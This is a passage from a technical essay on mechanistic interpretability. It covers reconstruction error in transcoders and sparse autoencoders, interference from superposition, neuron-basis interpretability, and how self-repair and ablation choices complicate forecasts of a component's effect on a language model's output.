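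Each edge also sums the contributions of all the heads that carry an effect, as Anthropic's researchers explained in a 2025 follow-up in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Newer work, covered later, breaks attention scores down into pairs of features, as in a 2026 article in the same journal, or adds interpretable attention units to the replacement model, as in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

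### What a reconstruction score leaves out

Much of the research on reconstruction error concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs its own input, an activation vector, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually score it by how much of the activations' variance it explains.

The unexplained part is partly predictable from the model's activations, so it may not average out over many prompts as random noise might. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used only linear functions of the original activations to predict the errors of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. These functions predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size, though the figures ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the size across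 autoencoders. An error that depends on the activations in this way will change systematically when the prompt changes, so holding it constant can bias a forecast.

Larger dictionaries helped, but they mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. As the dictionary grew, the part of the error that Engels and colleagues could not predict linearly stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Both this part and the linearly predictable part increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

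The score itself can also mislead. In many language models, a few dimensions of the stream take enormous values at certain tokens, largely regardless of the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that because of these massive activations, a single direction can carry up to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder can earn a nearly perfect score by reconstructing that one direction. If w is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fractions satisfy

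unexplained(total) = w · unexplained(direction) + (1 − w) · unexplained(rest)

The autoencoders reproduced the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero, and

unexplained(rest) ≈ unexplained(total) / (1 − w)

If the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), a total error of 0.2% means that 20% of the variance outside that direction is missing, a factor of 100. For Qwen-2.5-7B the factor was about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about a particular prompt would have to be.

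Delisle and Tan also found a problem with measuring how much each feature matters. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Several features together reconstruct the dominant direction, and their other parts cancel out. Ablating one of them breaks the cancellation, so a large measured effect may come from how the autoencoder split up the vector. This confound was much smaller in the Gemma 2 models and in some publicly released autoencoders that normalize their inputs. The factor of 890 therefore can't be applied to Anthropic's 11.5% and 21.7%, which also concern only MLP outputs, not the whole residual stream.

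Variance explained, even when measured accurately, does not measure how much of a model's behavior is explained. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests transcoders against a simpler method that keeps only the most active of a model's own neurons and passes their output through a small learned correction. In Gemma 3 4B and other models, the simpler method reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its final token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Further corrections improved the reconstruction without improving the probabilities. The comparison may favor the neurons, because the training of the correction directly rewarded matching the output probabilities, but it does show that a method can reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately and still match the model's token probabilities less closely.

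They also compared slopes, meaning how much an MLP layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. A forecast about a changed prompt depends on these slopes. In Gemma 3 4B, the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Almost all of that agreement came from features that closely copied single neurons, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own. Ameisen and colleagues liken their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which normally matches both the value and the slope of a function at a point. Their model is guaranteed to match only the value.

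Cross-layer transcoders can also shorten the computation. On an analogy prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven Copenhagen features when each layer had its own transcoder. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides the intermediate steps if the original model uses them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the model's behavior but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. If the original model goes from A to B to C and the replacement goes straight from A to C, the replacement will predict that ablating B has no effect on C.

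### Narrow tasks and larger models

Some replacement models do much better than 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks from an AI agent's memory system: extracting a fact from a conversation; choosing whether to add, update or delete a memory; and answering a question from stored memories. They used 50 prompts per task and a separate transcoder for each layer. Each replacement model's top token matched the original model's on 97.3% to 98.7% of the prompts, or all but two to four of the 150. The average KL divergence was at most 0.0026, so the probabilities were also very close.

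This comparison warrants caution for two reasons. First, the test's description leaves unclear whether the replacement models included error terms. If they did, near-perfect agreement follows by construction. Second, the prompts were much more constrained than Anthropic's. Each ended partway through a fixed output format, which often leaves few plausible next tokens, whereas Anthropic had removed tokens that were easy for its model to predict.

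Replacement models may still be more accurate on narrow tasks, especially when researchers train them for those tasks. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models only on medical text. On such text, these autoencoders explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones with similar numbers of features, and less of their error was linearly predictable. Prompts like the hotel example are also narrow, so forecasts for them might be better than the 50% figure suggests. Researchers could test this by running the replacement model without error terms on label prompts of several lengths and comparing its margins with the original model's in nats.

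Matching outputs also doesn't guarantee a usable circuit. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, where the match was 98.7%, ablating the ten main features of the fact-extraction circuit changed the probability of the answer by only 0.004 more than ablating random features did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.697.

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be the most recent frontier model with a detailed set of published circuits, although Anthropic has since released several newer generations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2026 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that used attribution graphs to confirm an explanation of one behavior, but it does not specify which of the three models the graphs describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and nearly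 twice the reconstruction error, so accuracy measured on small models may overstate the method's accuracy on the largest ones.

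## Interference between features that share the same directions

Even if a transcoder reproduced every MLP output perfectly, and so needed no error terms, its features would still overlap because of superposition. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if there are more than d features, some pairs must have a nonzero dot product. Measuring one feature then also picks up a little of the others, an unwanted contribution that researchers call interference.

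### How much noise the overlap adds

Treat the residual stream at one token as a sum of feature directions wⱼ, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength aⱼ of its feature. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product with its direction:

wᵢ · x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summing over all j other than i

The second term is the interference. If the directions are random, each dot product wᵢ · wⱼ averages zero. Its variance is 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, for a random direction, all d of them have the same expected value. If k other features are active with strength 1 and their overlaps are independent, the variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

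In Llama-3.1-8B the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. The 18-layer model's transcoder has an average of 88 active features. If that many other features were active here, the noise would be √(88/4096), or about 0.15, and a "complaint" feature with a true strength of 1 would measure between 0.85 and 1.15 about two-thirds of the time. With 235 active features, which is the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the noise would be about 0.24. A single unrelated feature of strength 10 would typically add about 0.16.

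Inactive features pick up the same noise. If a researcher counted every feature that read above 0.5 as active, about 320 out of each million inactive features would be wrongly counted, more than the 88 that are active. Transcoders learn better readouts than a plain dot product, partly to avoid these false positives.

The formula also assumes that the overlaps are independent, and in a label prompt they may not be. Every line has an arrow and a label, so many of the same features are active on every line and overlap with the complaint feature in the same way. An error at one label token would then tend to repeat at the next, so a longer prompt would not average it out. In the extreme case, where all 88 overlaps have the same sign, the interference is 88/64, or about 1.4, which is larger than the feature.

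Keeping typical interference, √(k/d), below a fixed level takes a width d proportional to the number of active features k, while keeping extreme interference, k/√d, below that level takes a width proportional to k². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports theoretical bounds of roughly this form. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in their number, whereas sparse optimization, which searches for the few features that best explain the vector, needs only a linear width, up to a logarithmic factor.

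### What the toy models establish

Much of this theory comes from toy models that Anthropic researchers trained in 2022. The smallest example stores two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). These readouts are exact when only one feature is active and wrong when both are. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that the ReLU readout misses goes to zero, whereas any linear readout misses at least half.

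In the toy models, a network trained on sparse features can represent more features than it has dimensions, with a nonlinearity suppressing the small interference between them. This suppression also shrinks the real values, so a forecaster who reads feature strengths from such a network would get numbers that are systematically too low. But the toy models start from known features, and nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model to compare the readings with.

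Later work distinguishes storing features from computing new ones. According to the survey, for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. Noise estimates based on storage, like the one above, may therefore be too low for layers that also compute.

### Steering one feature moves others

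Overlap also affects interventions. Adding a feature's direction to the stream with strength 10 changes the readings of a great many unrelated features, typically by 10/64, or about 0.16. Most of these features stay below their thresholds, so the change has no effect, but some cross them. The added direction may also overlap with the vectors for "bar" and "foo", which would change the margin directly.

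This calculation still assumes that doubling the push doubles the change. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found cases where that fails badly. He trained one steering vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. He built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often ordinary features do, but they do show that a forecaster can't assume steering effects always add.

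It may be easier to predict whether a feature will steer a model's behavior at all. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections, its links to later parts of the model, help predict this. Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts like preliminary results at a lab meeting. If the finding holds, the connections are informative despite interference, and a researcher could use them to choose a feature before steering anything. A forecast in nats would also need the size of the effect.

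### Connections between features that never act together

The direct connection between two transcoder features is a virtual weight, which is the dot product of the vector the earlier feature writes to the residual stream and the vector the later feature uses to read from it. On any prompt, multiplying the earlier feature's activation by this weight gives its direct contribution to the later feature.

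Almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active on the same token. If 1,000 unrelated connections each have a typical size of 1/64, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.5, enough to obscure a real connection with a weight of 0.3. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

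They then checked how many connections in the 18-layer model are ever used. They sampled 1,000 features, spread equally across the layers, from those in their graphs for addition prompts. For every connection into or out of these features, they recorded whether both ends were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. As expected, most of the connections with the smallest weights went unused. But even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, the largest one in a million, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together.

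Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive of interference but not conclusive, because their sample may have missed the rare tokens where such a connection matters. Negative weights are even harder to judge, because a strong negative weight can prevent the later feature from activating. The two features would then never be active together because the connection works.

One remedy is to rescale each weight by how the two features behave on real text:

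adjusted weight = V × average(aₛaₜ) / average(aₜ)

Here V is the virtual weight, and aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features. The adjusted weight is zero for pairs that are never active together, and for the games feature, many more of the top connections made sense. But some extremely small weights rank near the top because their features are often active together, and inhibition is still hard to see. The averages also come from ordinary text, so if a new kind of prompt activated an unusual pair, the forecast would leave out their connection.

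Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compressed a known circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions, and the real and interfering weights overlapped in size. They propose defining interference either as the difference between the model's weights and those of an ideal model without superposition, or by whether removing a weight makes the model's predictions worse. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

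Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the second definition to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model's largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, but it usually has very little effect because other paths through the model lower the score of "utions" enough to make it implausible.

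They estimated the effect of every virtual weight on the output probabilities and removed the weakest first. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. So most interference in this model barely affects the output, which should help in forecasting average behavior. But the expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is about 50 million. Roughly half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average, so even a better filter would probably leave many weights to account for.

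Large weights can also cancel each other out. For a feature that activates on newlines, the largest positive weights from the input came from token positions, but a second route through attention also carried position information, and the two contributions almost exactly offset each other. Counting only one route would have greatly overstated how much the feature depends on its position in the text.

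### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several results from 2026 suggest that many researchers gave up on neurons too early. This matters for forecasting because the model computes a neuron's activation itself, so researchers can read it exactly, with no √(k/d) noise or reconstruction error.

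Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He says that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1.

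One well-known neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of neurons became easy to interpret, whereas he had originally found almost none that were interpretable. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, and did not combine unrelated concepts. If superposition were simply a response to a shortage of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mixed such concepts.

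The evidence for language models is less direct. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He warns that the figures depend on where one draws the line, especially on how many weak activations one includes. This makes forecasting difficult, because weak activations may matter little for naming a neuron's job but still add to the margin.

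In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the score of "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a question about the Gospels (John, the author of the fourth). It looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

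Critics doubt that this makes whole models much easier to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

If the neuron results hold in larger models, they would remove most of the difficulty in reading strengths, at least for MLP layers, but they would help less with the other two problems. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons that all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their directions must overlap even if each neuron has a clear function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which gives no reason to expect smaller side effects. The harmful connection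 from "IN" to "utions" runs between two tokens, so it would exist regardless of the units used to describe the MLP layer.

The number of neurons in the sum also matters, because errors in their predicted effects can accumulate. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, present neurons as sparse and predictable units. In their test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer chosen for a token raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If each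 neuron's predicted effect had an independent error of the same size, the error in the total would be about 4.5 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest.

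## Measuring a component's effect when other components compensate

Reading a component's activation exactly doesn't show how much the component contributes to the answer. Ablating it and recording how far the margin falls doesn't isolate its contribution either, because later components take its output as part of their input. Removing it changes their outputs too, so the measured fall combines the loss of the component with the response of everything after it. A forecaster therefore can't ablate each component in turn and add up the results.

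### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions from causal inference to separate a component's total effect from its direct effect. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the output when all later components recompute as usual. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter holds every other component at its original value, so that only the changed component's own term in the logit sum differs.

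One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own term and may also damage later components that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most layers and prompts in the model they studied. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

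self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

The same subtraction works for margins. Suppose a head's direct effect is 1.0 nat toward "bar", but ablating it lowers the margin by only 0.3 nats. The self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7 nats, and a forecast based on the direct effect would be more than three times the actual change. Gao and Gao based their forecast for seven heads on direct effects, and it was too large. Self-repair may be one reason, although their interval was too wide to tell.

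### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair while checking their circuit in GPT-2 small. Ablating all three name movers together, the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, reduced the margin by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects in the ablated model and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, while others copied both names equally or favored the wrong one. They guessed that the cause of the self-repair was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

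McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared every later layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later MLP layers also stopped lowering the top answer's logit. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

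The most encouraging result for forecasting in *The Hydra Effect* is at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating compensation to direct effect explained 92% of the variance across prompts. For this layer and this kind of prompt, discounting the direct effect by a fixed fraction would be a reasonable correction.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether such regularity holds more widely. They ablated single heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention heads or MLP layers after them.

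### Where the compensation comes from

In the last layer, the only thing left to compensate is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure S of its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream to a new size S′, the model divides by a smaller number and everything remaining in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a last-layer head, written here for the margin:

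change in margin = (S/S′ − 1) × old margin + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If S/S′ is 1.02 and the old margin is 10 nats, the first term adds back 0.2 nats. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream because the head's output often points in a similar direction to other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They consider this estimate rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

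Another source of compensation is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, in which some neurons subtract part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1.0 nat to the margin and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the margin falls by only 0.3 and the neuron appears to have repaired 0.7. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

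Attention heads can do the same. Copy-suppression heads attend to a name that earlier heads have promoted and lower its logit, and they subtract less when the earlier heads stop promoting it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributes on sentences like the one about Mary and John:

fall in margin = direct contribution removed − reduced suppression − net response of other components − change in normalization

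Ablating the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name caused the rest of the model to compensate by 0.97 nats. Of this, 0.32 nats came from reduced suppression of the name, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from normalization. Gao and Gao's label circuit also contains heads that suppress an answer, so ablation could reduce suppression there too.

### Why a variable discount is worse than a large one

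Rushing and Nanda found that, for the same head, later components restored anywhere from almost none of the direct effect to more than all of it. When they restored more than all of it, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, they could see no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. A forecaster therefore can't predict that change by multiplying the direct effect by a constant, as they could with 0.3 if later components always restored 70%.

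Suppose other components repair 40% of the damage from ablating a head on half the prompts and 100% on the other half. The average repair is 70%, so if the head contributes 1.0 nat, the forecaster predicts a net effect of 0.3 nats. The true effect is 0.6 nats on the first half and zero on the second, so every forecast is off by 0.3 nats, the full size of the predicted effect. The forecast is correct on average only if new prompts come in the same mix. If longer prompts were all of the first kind, the forecast for them would be half the true value.

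Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance to people who search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even when compensation greatly reduces the measured effects, it rarely changes which components look important. This helps forecasters little because they need to know the size of the effect.

How much other components compensate can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one of GPT-2 small's name movers during fine-tuning on the same task. Its self-repair grew roughly linearly and then shifted abruptly, so a correction measured before fine-tuning would have been wrong afterward.

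### Why single ablations do not add up

Redundancy causes a separate problem when the forecaster adds up effects. Take two components, A and B, either of which can supply the answer on its own (the numbers are invented):

| Ablated | Margin | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
| A | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Ablating A and B separately raises the loss by a total of 0.2 nats, while ablating them together raises it by 2.5. The 2.3-nat difference is an interaction between the two components and can't be assigned to either one alone. If B instead only processed what A wrote, ablating either one would raise the loss by 2.5 nats, and so would ablating both. The single effects would then add up to 5.0 nats, overstating the joint effect.

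GPT-2 small's name movers behave partly like the redundant pair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers changed the margin by 0.28 nats, from an original 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so testing components one at a time in the intact model can't tell the two apart.

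They ablate each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablation grows when the name movers are gone. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based only on the intact model. The method requires the researcher to already know which heads to remove, and it identifies backups but does not estimate every interaction. A circuit of 26 heads has 325 pairs and 2,600 triples, each of which may have its own interaction.

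Interactions can even change the sign of a contribution. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that ablating GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 nats, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 nats to the margin while the circuit was intact. After the circuit was ablated, ablating them as well raised the margin by 1.08 nats, so by then they were pushing the output toward the wrong name.

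The results for one name mover show how much a head's measured effect can depend on the state of the other components. Restoring its normal output in an otherwise corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58 nats, while corrupting it in an otherwise normal run lowered the margin by 0.29 nats, so neither figure measures the head's contribution in general. Three of the eight supposed backups had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they seem to contribute even when the name movers are working.

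Some circuits may not have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use for the concept of animacy, repeated the same search, and found almost nothing that could do the task, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. For induction heads, the evidence is mixed. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that later components don't compensate when these heads are removed. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), however, ablating each model's five main induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from seeing random tokens repeated. The low figures could reflect compensation, or other heads may have produced most of the gain even before the ablation.

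### What to put in the component's place

The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several replacements on GPT-2 small, again using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured how far each ablation shifted the model's predictions from the original ones. The last column gives this shift for the median head or MLP layer, relative to optimal ablation.

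| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? | 9.0 |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt | What happens if it carries information about a different input? | 5.6 |
| Mean | Its average output | What does the part that varies between prompts contribute? | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt without the relevant information | What does the task-specific part contribute? | 1.1 |
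| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without information from this component? | 1.0 |

Li and Janson explain the differences by distinguishing deletion from spoofing. All of these replacements delete information about the prompt. A replacement can also spoof, by inserting false information or a combination of signals that did not occur in training, which adds to the measured damage. To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

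Optimal ablation doesn't remove self-repair from the measurement, because later components still recompute. It gives the smallest total effect that any constant can produce, so it favors constants that let other components compensate well. The result measures importance as Li and Janson define it, but a forecaster adding up direct effects needs a different quantity.

Zero ablation also has a problem with normalization. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. Mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over their normal sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. An average over label prompts would likewise preserve anything a head does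 on all of them.

### Does compensation affect ordinary prompts?

Setting a head's output to zero puts the model into a state that no user's prompt produces. Self-repair is therefore arguably partly an artifact of the intervention, in which case it should affect forecasts about natural prompts less. Rushing and Nanda take this possibility seriously. They first assumed that models repair themselves by design, but normalization produces some self-repair as a mathematical side effect, and they suspect that other cases will have similarly mundane explanations.

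Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This can happen even when every number comes from a real input. For example, if natural activations fill a circle, combining one point's horizontal coordinate with another's vertical coordinate can give a point outside it. Grant and colleagues constructed examples in which such activations open pathways that no natural input uses. They also describe cases where the departure is harmless, and they do not establish how often harmful departures occur in language models.

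The same two measurements can lead to different forecasts, depending on how the other components compensate. In the earlier example, the head writes 1.0 nat, and removing it lowers the margin by 0.3. Suppose a longer prompt makes the head write 1.5. If the compensation comes from a backup that acts only when the head writes nothing, the margin rises by the full extra 0.5. If it comes from a neuron that always subtracts 70% of what the head writes, the margin rises by only 0.15.

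*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested for the second pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged factual statements as true or false, and each statement was paired with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their activations on the two paired statements, which kept each neuron within its natural range, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed.

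For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the neurons' activation. Of these, 52 worked against the neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines the researchers fitted at three activation levels predicted the contributions at two new levels with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. In GPT-2 small, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also changed roughly linearly, and all seven worked against the signal.

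On this account, an ablation reveals opposition that already existed. The account also explains why the replacement value matters. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. If we rescale these values to +1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero puts it at −4, far outside the range where the researchers confirmed a linear relationship. The same ablation would push a pair with a smaller difference even further.

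The evidence covers only one kind of question, and the researchers chose the 81 units because their weights pointed toward words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The evidence still counts against ignoring self-repair on natural prompts. Forecasters can use a stable slope measured within the natural range, but they can't use compensation that is unpredictable.

Components' effects may be easier to add up when the prompts being compared are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of an interaction is limited by how far the component's output moves multiplied by how far the rest of the stream moves. As both distances shrink, interactions shrink faster than the effects themselves. In GPT-2 small, restoring heads ranked them in nearly the same order as corrupting them when the two prompts differed only by swapped names (a correlation of 0.92),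 but not when the names were unrelated (0.51). Even a small change can have a total effect that differs from its direct effect, because a neuron that cancels 70% of the direct effect does so however small that effect is. Going from four examples to eight also may not be a small change.

Compensation also occurs when the heads stay active. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 nats, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

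### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models of different sizes. Ablating the same number of heads removes different amounts of direct contribution in different models, so they adjusted the ablations to remove about 0.8 nats from each, then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share reaching the output |
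|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The negative numbers mean the margin rose. In the three smaller models, later components more than made up for the damage, while in the three larger ones most of the damage reached the output. A forecaster who applied the discount measured in the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the next size up would have expected almost no effect.

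Part of the reason is that the smaller models have more suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 nats from the margin in the smallest model, compared with 0.2 in the largest. The largest model still has backups, but they are harder to detect. When the researchers held 34 responding heads at their original outputs, the fall in margin grew from 0.58 to 0.88 nats, although the direct contributions of all the other attention heads had risen by only 0.07 in total. The researchers suggest that the heads' changes may partly cancel, but they have not tested this.

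Gupta and colleagues' comparison is a better test of how repair changes with model size than the induction-head results, which seem to show the opposite trend. GPT-2 large lost the least of any model when its five main induction heads were removed, but five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and that experiment did not match the amount of direct contribution removed across models. Gupta and colleagues' comparison covers only one task, however, and stops at 12 billion parameters, far below current frontier models.

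## Task information spread over many attention heads

Redundancy is hard to correct for even when a few heads dominate, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. In-context learning adds a further problem because the model has to infer the task from the examples, and this information may be spread over three heads or dozens. A forecaster can measure three heads carefully, but when there are dozens, each has only a small effect, and the forecaster has to predict how the sum of those effects changes with the prompt.

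### One vector for a whole task

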